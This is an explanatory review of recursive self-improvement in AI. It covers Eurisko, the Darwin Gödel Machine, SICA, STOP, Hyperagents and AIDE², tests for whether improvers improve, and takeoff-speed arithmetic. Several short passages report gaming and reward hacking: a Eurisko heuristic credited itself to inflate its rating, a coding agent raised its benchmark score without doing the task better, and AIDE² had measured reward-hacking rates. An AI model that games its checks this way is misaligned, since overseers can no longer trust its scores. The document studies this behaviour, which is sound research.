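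Some models now also learn in use. Developers usually train a model and freeze it before putting it to work, but *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews two alternatives. In test-time learning, the system updates part of its state while it works, such as its prompt, a small add-on set of parameters, or all of its parameters. When it has no correct answers to learn from, it relies on substitutes, such as adjusting itself to make its predictions less uncertain. In test-time scaling, the system spends more computation on a problem, perhaps by trying several solutions and checking them, but typically isn't changed afterward.

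LessWrong's further claim that learning programs can't adapt to new situations without human help is therefore out of date. But the survey's title uses "self-improving" broadly. A model that tries a problem ten times, picks the best answer and retains nothing from the attempts has given a better answer without modifying itself. If it instead updates its parameters by a rule that its developers chose, it has improved itself, although the rule remains the same.

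Combining the two comes closer to recursion. Niu and colleagues describe systems that use extra computation to produce better material to learn from. A model might answer a question many times, take the most common answer as correct, and train on it. If the training works, the next majority vote will be more reliable and give the model better material to train on. The retained change has then improved one of the steps that produce later changes, even though the learning rule stays the same. The same process can also reinforce errors, because a model that is usually wrong about some kind of question will take the wrong answer as correct, train on it, and give it more often next time.

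### What a fragment lacks

A seed AI project would spend its early years producing programs that are not seed AIs. Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization* treats general intelligence as a "supersystem" of specialised processes that depend on each other. It describes five levels, from code through the senses and concepts to thoughts and deliberation, so any one component would provide only a small part of general intelligence.

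The term "prehuman AI", from Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary, covers some of these early products. It means an AI of below-human ability and intelligence. This may be an infant-like or tool-level AI, one that has only a single facet of cognition or lacks some key facets, or a fairly mature AI still well below the human level. For the mature kind, Yudkowsky more often used "infrahuman", which implied a capacity for general thought.

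"Prehuman" thus covers very different programs. It includes both a crude but complete mind that can already make small changes to itself and a program that can only recognise shapes. A fragment is a component or early version that performs some cognitive function but can't improve itself. It could even be better than a person at that function.

A vision module built for a seed AI is an ordinary program when used on its own. The glossary describes a "sensory modality", such as vision, as a module with data structures for representing its subject, processes that pick out features and patterns, and an interface through which the rest of the mind can form concepts. Separated from that mind, the module takes in an image and outputs a description, and a company could install it in a sorting machine. The words "designed for" in the definition of a seed AI refer to the design of the whole system,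 and being built for such a system doesn't enable the module to rewrite anything.

A planner on its own is also an ordinary tool. Given a goal, some facts and a list of possible actions, it returns a sequence of actions, perhaps for moving goods around a warehouse. It won't plan changes to its own code, because that code isn't among the facts and editing it isn't among the actions.

To make the planner improve itself, its builders could give it a description of its own code, a list of possible edits, a criterion such as shorter planning time, and tests. They would also need to let it install an edit that passes and continue from the changed version. If a general improvement to the planning method passed the tests, the planner would get better at planning edits as well as deliveries.

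The same additions would do less for the vision module. An outside program could edit the module's code and keep whichever version recognised the most images, but that program would be no better at editing afterwards, because better vision doesn't help with rewriting software unless it is used to look at code. Fragments are therefore much closer to a seed AI when their own function is part of how software gets improved.

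It is easy to give a program a description of itself but hard to make the program understand it. According to the glossary, some ordinary programming languages are called "reflective" because a program can obtain information about its own code, such as a list of the operations that an object supports. But the warehouse planner could hold a perfect copy of its own source code and still be unable to identify which lines were worth changing.

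### How sharp the boundary is

Two of the three questions have answers that vary by degree. One system may be able to change its settings, another its search routine, and another almost all of its code. Programmers can also hand over the criterion gradually. At first they may have to tell a seed AI that a faster memory routine is better. A more capable version could work that out from a broader goal, though the programmers would still have supplied that goal.

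Whether a kept change affects how the system makes the next one looks more like a yes-or-no question. The digit reader fails this test because its learning rule stays the same, while the time-limited compiler passes because its search speeds up. But the test is easy to pass. The compiler passes it and then stops improving within a few rounds, as would many other unremarkable programs. Programs that pass still differ by degree in how much of the work of improvement they can improve and how long they can keep going, and no particular number of rounds makes a program a seed AI.

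Yudkowsky's own plan had no such moment either. His 2001 milestones describe three stages. In the first, the system modifies itself unintelligently while its builders work towards general intelligence. In the second, it begins to modify itself using that intelligence and an understanding of its own design. In the third, its skills reach the human level, possibly with the help of more hardware. He expected the first two stages to overlap considerably, with the system starting to modify itself deliberately before its capacity for deliberation was complete.

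He still set a deadline. The structure meant to keep the system benevolent had to be complete by the time the system either rewrote itself in machine code of its own making or showed significant creativity in modelling itself. A deadline seems sensible when the boundary is gradual and noticing too late would be dangerous, although the people watching would largely have to judge for themselves what counts as "significant creativity".

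A gradual boundary also makes inspection harder. The warehouse planner, the test suite and the program that installs updates could each pass a review as ordinary software, and a small change in permissions could then connect them into a loop. A reviewer would have to check whether anything the system produces can reach the code that proposes, tests or installs its next change.

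## Experiments with programs that rewrite their own code

Programs have rewritten parts of their own code for more than forty years, and several have become better at their tasks by doing so. It is harder to establish whether any of them also became better at improving themselves, and few experiments have tested this properly.

### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, built Eurisko at Stanford University around 1980. It grew out of AM, his earlier program for exploring mathematics, which relied on heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at the extreme cases of a concept. AM started with sets, went on to numbers and rediscovered the primes, but then produced fewer and fewer interesting results. Lenat blamed the heuristics, which he had written with sets in mind. They gave poor guidance about numbers, and AM could not write better ones.

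Eurisko's heuristics could work on other heuristics, or on themselves, because the program stored them in the same form as any other concept. Each was a record with separate entries for when the rule applied, what it did and a rating of its worth. If a rule usually wasted effort but occasionally produced something useful, for example, another rule could make a copy with narrower conditions, and Eurisko would use the copy more often if its rating was higher.

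The best-known result came in 1981, when Lenat used Eurisko to design a fleet that won the national championship of a space-battle game, *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again with a new fleet in 1982. But Lenat had regularly reviewed the program's results and discarded the bad ideas. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the victory and Eurisko about 40.

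Eurisko's gains eventually dwindled, as AM's had. In a 1984 paper on why the two programs appeared to work, Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed much of this to how the programs stored their ideas. A short program in Lisp, the language Lenat used, often corresponds to a simple mathematical concept, so a small change to it often produces another worthwhile concept. As AM's concepts grew more complicated, their programs grew longer, and small changes mostly produced nonsense. Lenat had split Eurisko's heuristics into many small entries to avoid this problem, but that helped only while the entries suited the subject. He later placed more emphasis on Eurisko's lack of knowledge about the world, which left it unable to tell a promising idea from a silly one, and in 1984 he turned to building Cyc.

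Both explanations are plausible, though neither was tested in a controlled experiment. The criterion for rating heuristics was also a problem, because one heuristic got a high rating by adding its own name to the record of what had produced each valuable discovery. Because Lenat kept removing poor results, nobody can say how much the altered heuristics helped to find the next good ones.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

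Language models have made it much easier to propose changes to code. They are trained on an enormous amount of human code, so the programs they edit often still run and do something sensible. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and three colleagues published in 2025, uses a language model to evolve coding agents, which are programs that write and repair software.

The first agent, as Li, Li and Li (2026) describe it in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, is a foundation model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round then has five steps:

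1. The system picks a parent from the archive, its growing collection of agents. A high score improves an agent's chances, but low scorers can become parents too.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark and proposes a change to its scaffold, such as a new tool or a different working procedure.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code, and this copy is the child.
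4. The child attempts benchmark tasks in stages.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The developers ran 80 rounds, with one new child in each. They used two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent has to fix real problems from the code-sharing site GitHub well enough to pass hidden tests. Polyglot tests coding in several programming languages. The share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20.0 per cent for the first agent to 50.0 per cent for the best one, and the share of Polyglot tasks from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

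The foundation models stayed fixed throughout, so the gains came from the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, made all the edits and also ran the agents on SWE-bench, while OpenAI's o3-mini ran them on Polyglot. The improvements were ordinary. Later agents could view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, replace an exact piece of text instead of rewriting everything, notice when they had produced an empty fix and try again, and write several candidate fixes and rank them. Two agents both set out to make their editing more precise, but one scored 23.3 per cent and the other 40.5, so having the right idea wasn't enough.

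Some of the gain carried over to the other benchmark. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot, close to what the Polyglot run itself achieved. The benefit was small in the other direction, where the best Polyglot agent solved 24.5 per cent of SWE-bench. Scores on the tasks that guided the search are also a little inflated, because an agent selected for doing well on those tasks will usually do less well on the rest. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent, a much bigger gain than on the full benchmark.

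The developers also ran weakened versions of the machine to find out which parts mattered. The Polyglot scores below are for the 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any rounds | 20% | 14% |
| Full machine | 50% | 38% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive | 23% | 14% |

In the version that bears on recursion, the first agent makes every edit. Its agents still get better at the benchmark, even though the editor never changes. Li and colleagues dismiss this version as uncompetitive, which seems harsh, since it produced most of the improvement on SWE-bench, 19 of the 30 percentage points. Letting improved agents do the editing added the other 11, which is substantial if it holds up over repeated runs.

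The archive mattered more, since without it the machine gained only three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. An archive preserves changes that lower the score at first but may be necessary for a later change to work, like the sorted list and the new search routine, which help only together.

In the full SWE-bench run, 51.3 per cent of the children could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent in both the run without self-improvement and the run without the archive. Improved agents may have edited more carefully, but they were also editing their own improved code, which may have been harder to break.

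The developers reported as well that one agent, in a separate experiment, raised its score without doing the task any better.

### Letting the system change more

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite an agent's tools and working procedure, but it could not change the tests, the rules for choosing parent agents or the condition for adding an agent to the archive, all of which people had written. Other systems differ in which parts they can change.

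SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025), has a simpler loop in which the best agent so far edits its own codebase. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one run of fifteen rounds, SICA's peak score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17 to 53 per cent. The same tasks were used to choose the best agent and to report its score, so the final figure is probably too high. More importantly for recursion, SICA had no comparison run in which the original agent made every edit. Its agents clearly became better at fixing software, which is much of what an agent does when it edits itself, but the original agent might have produced most of the same gains.

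Gödel Agent (2025) can rewrite its own code while running, including the code that performs the improvement. In principle, this gives it more freedom than a system that keeps an archive of edited copies. Its developers tested it on reading comprehension, mathematics and general knowledge and reported gains, including over a series of 30 steps in mathematics. The results show that the rewriting works, but not whether the gains came from a better method of improvement or a better method of answering questions.

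STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer (2024), is narrower but better designed in one respect, because it measures skill at improvement itself. It starts with a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then applies that program to its own source code. It judges each new version by how well that version improves programs on other tasks. With GPT-4, the rewritten improver did better on held-out tasks over a few rounds and worked on new kinds of task without further changes. But it got worse with weaker models, which fits Yudkowsky's warning that the method yields nothing until there is some intelligence to use. STOP does not count its result as full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed.

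Unlike skill at coding, skill at grading mathematics or designing rewards for a robot doesn't help an agent rewrite itself. Hyperagents (2026) addresses this problem with a meta agent that makes the edits and can itself be edited. The system can therefore search directly for better ways of editing.

None of these systems changes the foundation model, but SEAL, which Niu and colleagues include in their survey, does. The model writes its own training examples, can also choose training settings, and then updates its own parameters. This is a deeper change than a new scaffold, but it is recursive only if the model also gets better at writing the examples or choosing the settings.

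### Do improved agents make better improvers?

The obvious test is to compare an evolving editor with a fixed one, but a higher score with the evolving editor would not prove that it had become better at editing. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's full run, the editor and the code it edits change together. If one run produces a very good edit by chance in the third round, every later round starts from better code, and the final score may be higher even if the later editors are no more skilful than the first.

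*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) recommends a swap test instead. The experimenter gives an early version of the editor and a late one the same copy of the same agent and the same budget, then compares the successors they produce on tasks not used in development. If the late editor's successors are consistently better, the editor has improved. To show that improvement compounds, the experimenter must repeat the test at several points and find that the advantage grows.

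Chen and colleagues read 114 studies of self-improving systems, 90 of which described their own work as recursive self-improvement. Of the 26 that claimed a system had become better at making improvements, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later version of the improver from the same starting point with a matched budget. Only 22 per cent of the 90 studies tested the products of two or more full reruns, so many of the remaining results could be due in good part to one lucky run.

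Luo and colleagues set an even stricter standard, designed for robots but applicable to software. They start with an improver that has learned something from earlier repairs, and ask two things of it. On new failures, it must produce better training procedures than it did before it had that knowledge. It must then use the knowledge to revise itself, and the revision has to pass this test:

score(R₁) > the larger of score(I₁) and score(R₀)

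I₁ is the improver with the knowledge it has acquired. R₁ is the new improver it makes by revising itself with that knowledge, and R₀ is the one it makes when the experimenters withhold the knowledge. Each improver's score measures how well a learner does under the procedures it produces. R₁ must beat I₁ to show that the revision was an improvement. It must also beat R₀ to show that the knowledge helped, because the improver might have revised itself just as well by trying again without it.

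Luo and colleagues found no controlled result that met either condition in the robot systems they reviewed. They regard the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed-editor comparison as the closest thing in software to meeting the second condition. It isn't a full test, partly because the same benchmark was used to select and evaluate the agents, and partly because it doesn't isolate what the improved editors had learned.

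Experiments with hyperagents were better controlled. On a task in which the system designs rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot, the median test score over five runs was 0.372 when the meta agent, the part that makes the edits, could improve itself. It was 0.213 over five runs when the original meta agent was kept for the same number of rounds. The developers also moved evolved hyperagents to a new task, grading answers to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, and held their meta agents fixed. These hyperagents achieved an improvement of 0.630, while the initial agent achieved none. The second result is more interesting because it tests the meta agent outside the run that produced it, so a lucky early edit on the robot task can't explain its success at improving a maths grader.

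Other experiments have had less favourable results. VERSE, a 2026 system, lets an optimiser revise its own prompts, skills and tools as well as those of the agent it is trying to improve. When the optimiser could check its changes by running code, the resulting agent solved 41.05 per cent of held-out software tasks, against 39.20 per cent with a fixed optimiser. A version that had the checks but did not revise itself reached 39.81 per cent, so self-revision added little more than one percentage point. Each version was run only once. Without the checks, self-revision never beat the starting agent on validation. SpecRSI, which trains its improver on completed searches, comes closer to a proper swap test because it compares the original and updated improvers on the same starting artefact. The original gained 5.7 percentage points and the updated one 6.9, a modest improvement.

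### A direct test at Weco AI

The most carefully reported attempt, described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), ended in a tie. The researchers' company, Weco AI, built a system called AIDE² to improve an agent for AI research. An outer agent rewrites the research agent's code. Each new version works on a set of research tasks with a fixed dollar budget, and the system keeps it only if it beats the best version so far on data the research agent never sees.

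In eight days the outer agent made 99 proposals, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four changes. The final agent also matched or beat the staff's agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the search. These results indicate that the research agent improved, though Weco was testing its own product. However, the staff's agent drove the outer loop throughout, so the agent making the improvements did not itself improve. Yampolskiy would call this self-improvement, but not recursive self-improvement.

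Srikanth and colleagues then ran an "ignition test". They put the improved agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop for 50 steps and compared it with the staff's agent doing the same job from the same starting point. After three runs each, the average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the staff's. The improved agent seemed to reach its final range sooner, after about 20 steps rather than 40, but the developers called the result inconclusive because they had only three runs of each agent, and more would have been too expensive.

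The agent from step 47 may have improved even though it tied with the staff's agent, a strong competitor that took two years to build and was not its ancestor. The original research agent might have been terrible at running the outer loop, in which case the accepted rewrites made a big difference. We can't tell from this experiment, because the original agent was never tested in that role.

The final agent gives some idea of what a self-improvement loop accumulates. It tried several strategies in parallel instead of always refining its best attempt, and it replaced the full history in its prompts with a short summary, which made them about fifty times shorter on two of the benchmarks. It also had a rule for avoiding high scorers that had only been lucky, but the rule never changed a choice when the outside tests were replayed. Its developers admit that they can't tell which parts matter and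 which are leftovers.

One of the changes in the final agent fixed a scoring script for one task, which had crashed whenever any single test case failed. The repair was sensible, but an agent with enough access to fix a broken test might also be able to weaken a sound one. The developers checked for reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure, on 38 cases of a kind that the search had not included. In this run, the rate fell from 55 to 32 per cent, or from 21 cases to 12. Nobody had selected for this decrease, and with so few cases from one lineage it would be rash to expect it in general.

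### Why a good score can mislead

All of these loops choose successors mainly by how well each candidate does a task. This is convenient, but an agent that is good at fixing software may still produce mediocre descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2026) provides some evidence of this. It found only weak correlations, from 0.27 to 0.44, between agents' own benchmark scores and the quality of their later descendants. A score that pooled the results of an agent's existing descendants predicted that quality much better, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.78.

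Choosing parents by the pooled score produced a best agent that solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7 per cent), against 32 (53.3 per cent) for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 30 (50.0 per cent) for SICA. Each method was run only once, so these small differences may well be noise. The correlations are the more valuable finding, because they suggest why a rising benchmark score is poor evidence of recursion.

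A loop can also pass its own tests indefinitely and achieve nothing. Luo and colleagues mention a simulated robot that went through 123 rounds of discovering skills. Its accepted changes kept passing their tests, but it never succeeded at the task they were for. Chen and colleagues cite a language model whose ratings of its own answers rose steadily while the share of correct answers stayed the same. In both cases, meeting the loop's criterion no longer meant progress toward the goal, and only an outside check revealed this.

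### Criteria and levels

Li and colleagues propose four criteria for what they call recursive self-design, one of several attempts to settle which systems count as recursive. People must be able to inspect and modify the target system, an AI-driven process must propose the changes, feedback from an outside task must influence which versions survive, and surviving versions must be able to serve as the starting point for later rounds. They judge that the Darwin Gödel Machine fully meets all four, while STOP and Gödel Agent meet most of them only in part.

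These criteria help exclude ordinary tuning, such as a search over temperature settings, but they are too weak to identify recursion. The Darwin Gödel Machine's non-recursive control, in which the first agent makes every edit, also meets all four as written, because an AI proposes the changes, a benchmark selects among them, and later rounds build on those selected. The ratings also somewhat favor one design. Gödel Agent loses marks for having no archive of earlier versions, although none of the four criteria requires one.

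*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a September 2026 survey, instead distinguishes three forms of improvement. Local improvement lasts for one episode, persistent adaptation carries over into later ones, and recursive development changes the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates. These categories fit SICA well. The survey classes SICA's edits as persistent and leaves open whether they are recursive, since that depends on how they affect later updates. But a system could make its update procedure worse and still fit the description of recursive development.

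*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) deals with that problem by grading the evidence on a scale. At level L0, a system adapts within one task and then forgets. L1 requires gains that last into later, independent attempts. At L2, the system's own revisions to its improvement process persist and govern later updates. L3 requires a controlled demonstration that the revised improver does better than the old one. Most experiments have not moved from L2 to L3. SICA and Gödel Agent belong at L2. The main run of AIDE² arguably reaches only L1, despite its excellent results, because none of the accepted changes went into the agent doing the rewriting. Hyperagents have the best claim to L3, though only on a couple of tasks.

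A scale like this also has a practical advantage over a list of design features. To move a system up to L3, a developer has to run the comparison and get a good result, not just give the system permission to edit more files.

The table compares the systems on the same question. "People" in the third column means that the developers chose the tasks or the measure of success, even where the system could interpret the results itself.

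| System | What it could rewrite | Who wrote the criterion | Did later improvement depend on earlier improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Its heuristics, including those that changed other heuristics | Lenat, though heuristics could affect the ratings | Unknown; Lenat weeded the results and there was no control |
| STOP | The program that improves other programs | People | Partly: the rewritten improver did better on new tasks with GPT-4, and worse with weaker models |
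| Gödel Agent | Its running code, including the part that improves it | People | Not shown |
| SICA | Its own codebase | People | Not shown; no run with a fixed editor |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's tools and working procedure | People | Probably: 50% against 39% with a fixed editor, but no swap test |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent that edits it | People | Yes on the robot task, 0.372 against 0.213; evolved editors also helped in a new subject |
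| AIDE² | The research agent's code, but not the outer loop's rule for choosing versions | People | Tested directly and inconclusive, 0.780 against 0.782 |

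## When each improvement helps produce the next

If a system passed every test of recursion, its ability might shoot up, climb steadily or almost stop growing. The outcome depends on how each gain compares with the one before it and how long each turn of the improvement loop takes.

### A loop in numbers

Let the first cycle add 10 points of ability on some scale, and let each later cycle add r times the previous gain. After n cycles the total gain is:

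10 + 10r + 10r² + … + 10rⁿ⁻¹

| r | First three gains | Total after 10 cycles | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5 | Just under 20 | Never reaches 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1 | 65 | Never reaches 100 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 10 more every cycle |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4 | About 260 | Each gain a fifth larger than the last |

Every row describes a recursive loop, since each gain helps produce the next, but the gains grow only in the last row. The rows are hard to tell apart early on. After three cycles the total is 27 points with r = 0.9 and 36 with r = 1.2, a difference that a noisy benchmark could easily hide. After twenty cycles the totals are 88 and almost 1,900.

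In practice r is unlikely to stay constant. For Yampolskiy's compiler it was 0.15 on the second pass and soon fell to roughly zero. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches will pick fewer apples once those branches are bare. But if the apples could somehow be used to get a taller robot, r could rise again for a while.

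The value of r also depends on the scale used to measure ability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of chess ratings. A program that gains 100 points on the usual Elo scale in every cycle has an r of 1. But each gain multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.78, so r is about 1.78 if ability is measured by those odds. Some scales can also reach infinity without the system becoming capable in general. If ability means the average time between mistakes, it becomes infinite once the system makes no mistakes on the tasks in question, though the system may still be very bad at everything else.

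### How long each cycle takes

The table counts cycles, and a cycle could take a second or a decade. Suppose the first takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as its predecessor:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

Infinitely many cycles would fit into two years. With r = 1, ability would pass every finite level before the two years ended, even though no cycle added more than 10 points. With r = 0.5, the total gain would stay below 20 points. If every cycle instead took 12 months, even r = 1.2 would add only 260 points in ten years.

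The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made a similar calculation in 1985. If computers do the research that doubles their own speed, each doubling halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, an infinite number of doublings would take four years in total.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a cycle the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. It proves that ability can become infinite by a finite date only if the cycle times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. For example, suppose the cycles last 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, with each length equal to 12 divided by the cycle's number. The cycles shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. Only finitely many therefore fit into any finite period, and ability stays finite no matter how large the gains are.

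Many economic models treat improvement as a continuous flow, so they leave out the effect of improvements arriving in steps. If ability starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square, it reaches infinity after one unit of time in a continuous model. If improvements instead arrive once per unit of time, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This growth is still explosive, but every value is finite.

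Physical limits prevent the cycle time from halving forever. In the example above, the eleventh cycle would take about eight and a half hours, the twenty-first about 30 seconds, and the fifty-first 28 nanoseconds. Light travels about eight metres in 28 nanoseconds, so a signal couldn't cross a large data centre before the cycle ended.

More ordinary limits would set in long before then. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly from Google DeepMind, point out that even very fast digital researchers would have to wait for the results of experiments. Better chips need factories, and chemical reactions take time however fast the researcher thinks. Some parts of an AI system also take much longer to improve than others. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* estimates that designing a better scaffold could take seconds, designing better pretraining (the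 first, long phase of a model's training) months, and developing a new generation of chip-making equipment decades. Scaffold design is the fastest of these loops, but it covers only a small part of what makes an AI capable, so it would probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changed.

If no cycle can take less than a month, the first four still take 22.5 months and each later one takes a month, so the system completes five cycles in two years instead of infinitely many. With r = 1, it would then gain 10 points a month, twelve times its original pace. A minimum cycle time therefore prevents infinite growth, but growth can still be fast. Even without an explosion, a tenfold speed-up of today's research would produce a decade of progress every year.

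### Is there a threshold?

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The physicists stacked uranium and graphite layer by layer, and the reaction kept dying out until each fission caused, on average, slightly more than one further fission. When they let that average reach 1.0006, the reaction doubled about every two minutes.

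Yudkowsky concluded that there is a huge difference between an improvement that leads to 0.9994 further improvements and one that leads to 1.0006. A project might add ability to its AI as steadily as Fermi's team added layers to their reactor, and still see a sudden change once each improvement led to more than one other. This is a good argument against expecting steady inputs to produce steady results. But even at 0.9994, a single improvement would eventually lead to more than 1,600 others, so a process below the threshold can still produce a lot of improvement.

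The reactor also shows why the generation time matters. At a multiplication factor of 1.0006, the reaction takes about 1,155 generations to double, so doubling in two minutes means each generation lasts about a tenth of a second. The average is that long only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerge seconds or even minutes late. If they had all emerged at once, the reaction would have doubled in about a second at the same multiplication factor, leaving much less time to push in a control rod.

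The analogy is weakest where it assumes a stable factor. Neutrons are interchangeable, but improvements differ in size and usually get harder to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) tries to account for this with a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. A system can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid below 1 if something else, such as spending, is driving it.

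In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treated the question as one about investment. He called the unknown quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a mind becomes when its work goes into faster hardware or better mind designs. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers had named a similar assumption the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true, a loop can keep going indefinitely, but the thesis is hard to establish.

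Some of Yudkowsky's evidence came from human evolution. Natural selection kept enlarging and reorganising our ancestors' brains for millions of years, which is unlikely to have happened if each improvement had brought much less benefit than the last. This counts against steeply diminishing returns over that range. However, selection favoured brains that led to more surviving children, which is different from favouring skill at designing minds, and those brains weren't designing their successors.

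Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether there is a level of ability, which he called "universality", at which a program can improve itself without limit. Many AI researchers thought not. They spoke of a "bootstrap fallacy", because decades of learning programs, including AM and Eurisko, had all eventually stopped making progress. Hall added that chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee, and that people may have a similar limit. Another argument was that a program learns quickly only if it starts with strong assumptions about what it will find, and these restrict what it can learn.

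Hall still thought universality was possible, mainly because of how science works. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions and eventually die, but the scientific community tries many sets of assumptions at once and has no obvious limit to what it can learn. He inferred that unlimited self-improvement would need a community of AIs as capable as research scientists, and that takeoff would therefore be slower than Bostrom and others feared.

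Hall also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. Programming has become one of AI's strongest skills, which removes one of his reasons for calm. His argument from science has held up better, but it concerns whether improvement has a ceiling, and we can infer little from it about speed. If each cycle adds 10 points divided by the cycle's number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the total has no ceiling, yet the first thousand cycles add only about 75 points.

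Scientific progress has required more and more effort. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They reply that a company could multiply the copies of an artificial researcher it runs by 20 within hours, or within weeks if it had to install new hardware. That is a strong answer for the thinking part of research, but the copies would still have to share the laboratory's experimental equipment, or the computing power it uses to test new models.

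### Hanson's objections

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson debated the speed and scale of self-improvement with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. People now call the exchange the AI-Foom debate, after the slang word "foom", which means a sudden takeoff by a single AI.

In an article from the same year, which Cunningham also quotes, Hanson wrote that machine intelligence could cut the doubling time of the world economy from about 15 years to somewhere between a week and a month. But he objected to the idea that one project could do this by itself, because it would have to overtake a world of other people and machines that were also improving and trading their results. He also thought that intelligence consists mostly of a great many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, with few grand principles behind them, so no single team could produce most of what it needed. He cited the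 computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a precedent, since Engelbart's team built tools to improve its own work and did not get far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky thought earlier economies were a poor guide to self-improving AI because people had never redesigned the minds that did the work. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet the two species differ enormously in what they can do. This suggested to him that a few changes in design can matter more than a large stock of knowledge.

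Since then, language models have learned from a vast stock of human writing, as Hanson's view would suggest. But one fairly simple kind of network was able to learn from nearly all of it, which fits Yudkowsky's view better.

Whether a lead can grow without the rest of the world catching up depends a good deal on the generation time. Suppose rivals need six months to copy an advance. If the leader's cycle takes a year, rivals catch up before the next advance arrives. If it takes a week, the leader is 26 cycles ahead by the time rivals have copied the first advance, and with r = 1.2 its gains are more than a hundred times as large as at the start. Hanson's objection is therefore strong while cycles are long, but much weaker if they become shorter than the time ideas take to spread.

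### Loops that run through many systems

Both men's positions allow for a self-improving system larger than a single program but smaller than the whole economy. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a loop that runs through AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. One model might write training code, researchers might choose the experiments, and a second model might check the results. No part of the loop has to change itself, as long as what the parts produce in one cycle increases the capacity for improvement in the next. Sienicki and Sienicki also caution that a feedback loop does not by itself determine how growth proceeds over time, as the table above illustrates.

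Genewein and colleagues describe three ways such a loop can work, each with a parallel in human history. "Genetic" improvement changes the AI's design, including its code and hardware. "Memetic" improvement accumulates things that later systems can reuse, such as tools, proofs and training data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess and Go, improved in this way by learning from its own games while its code stayed fixed. "Cooperative" improvement comes from specialisation, which frees resources that the group can reinvest. Even with plenty of physics books, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to spend his days farming.

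Human ability has recently grown mostly by the last two routes, which supports Baum's point about systems with a fixed core. Genewein and colleagues are less sure about specialisation among AIs, because today's "specialists" are often copies of one model with different instructions.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes another loop, in which revenue from better AI pays for computing power and data, which in turn produce better AI. The paper treats it as self-evident that this is already happening within AI companies.

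None of these arrangements is a seed AI, but they could grow as fast as one, so a forecast of speed based only on self-rewriting programs will leave them out. Human involvement usually lengthens the cycle. If an engineer needs two weeks to review each successor before it starts work, every cycle takes at least two weeks, however quickly the models write code.

### Measuring the loop

Most of the available figures come from AI companies and describe how much they use AI. Anthropic says that people wrote its code in the early years, chatbots then supplied short snippets, and agents have more recently taken over whole files. In September 2026 the company reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures. Even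 if the ratings are right, they don't measure how much faster the work goes.

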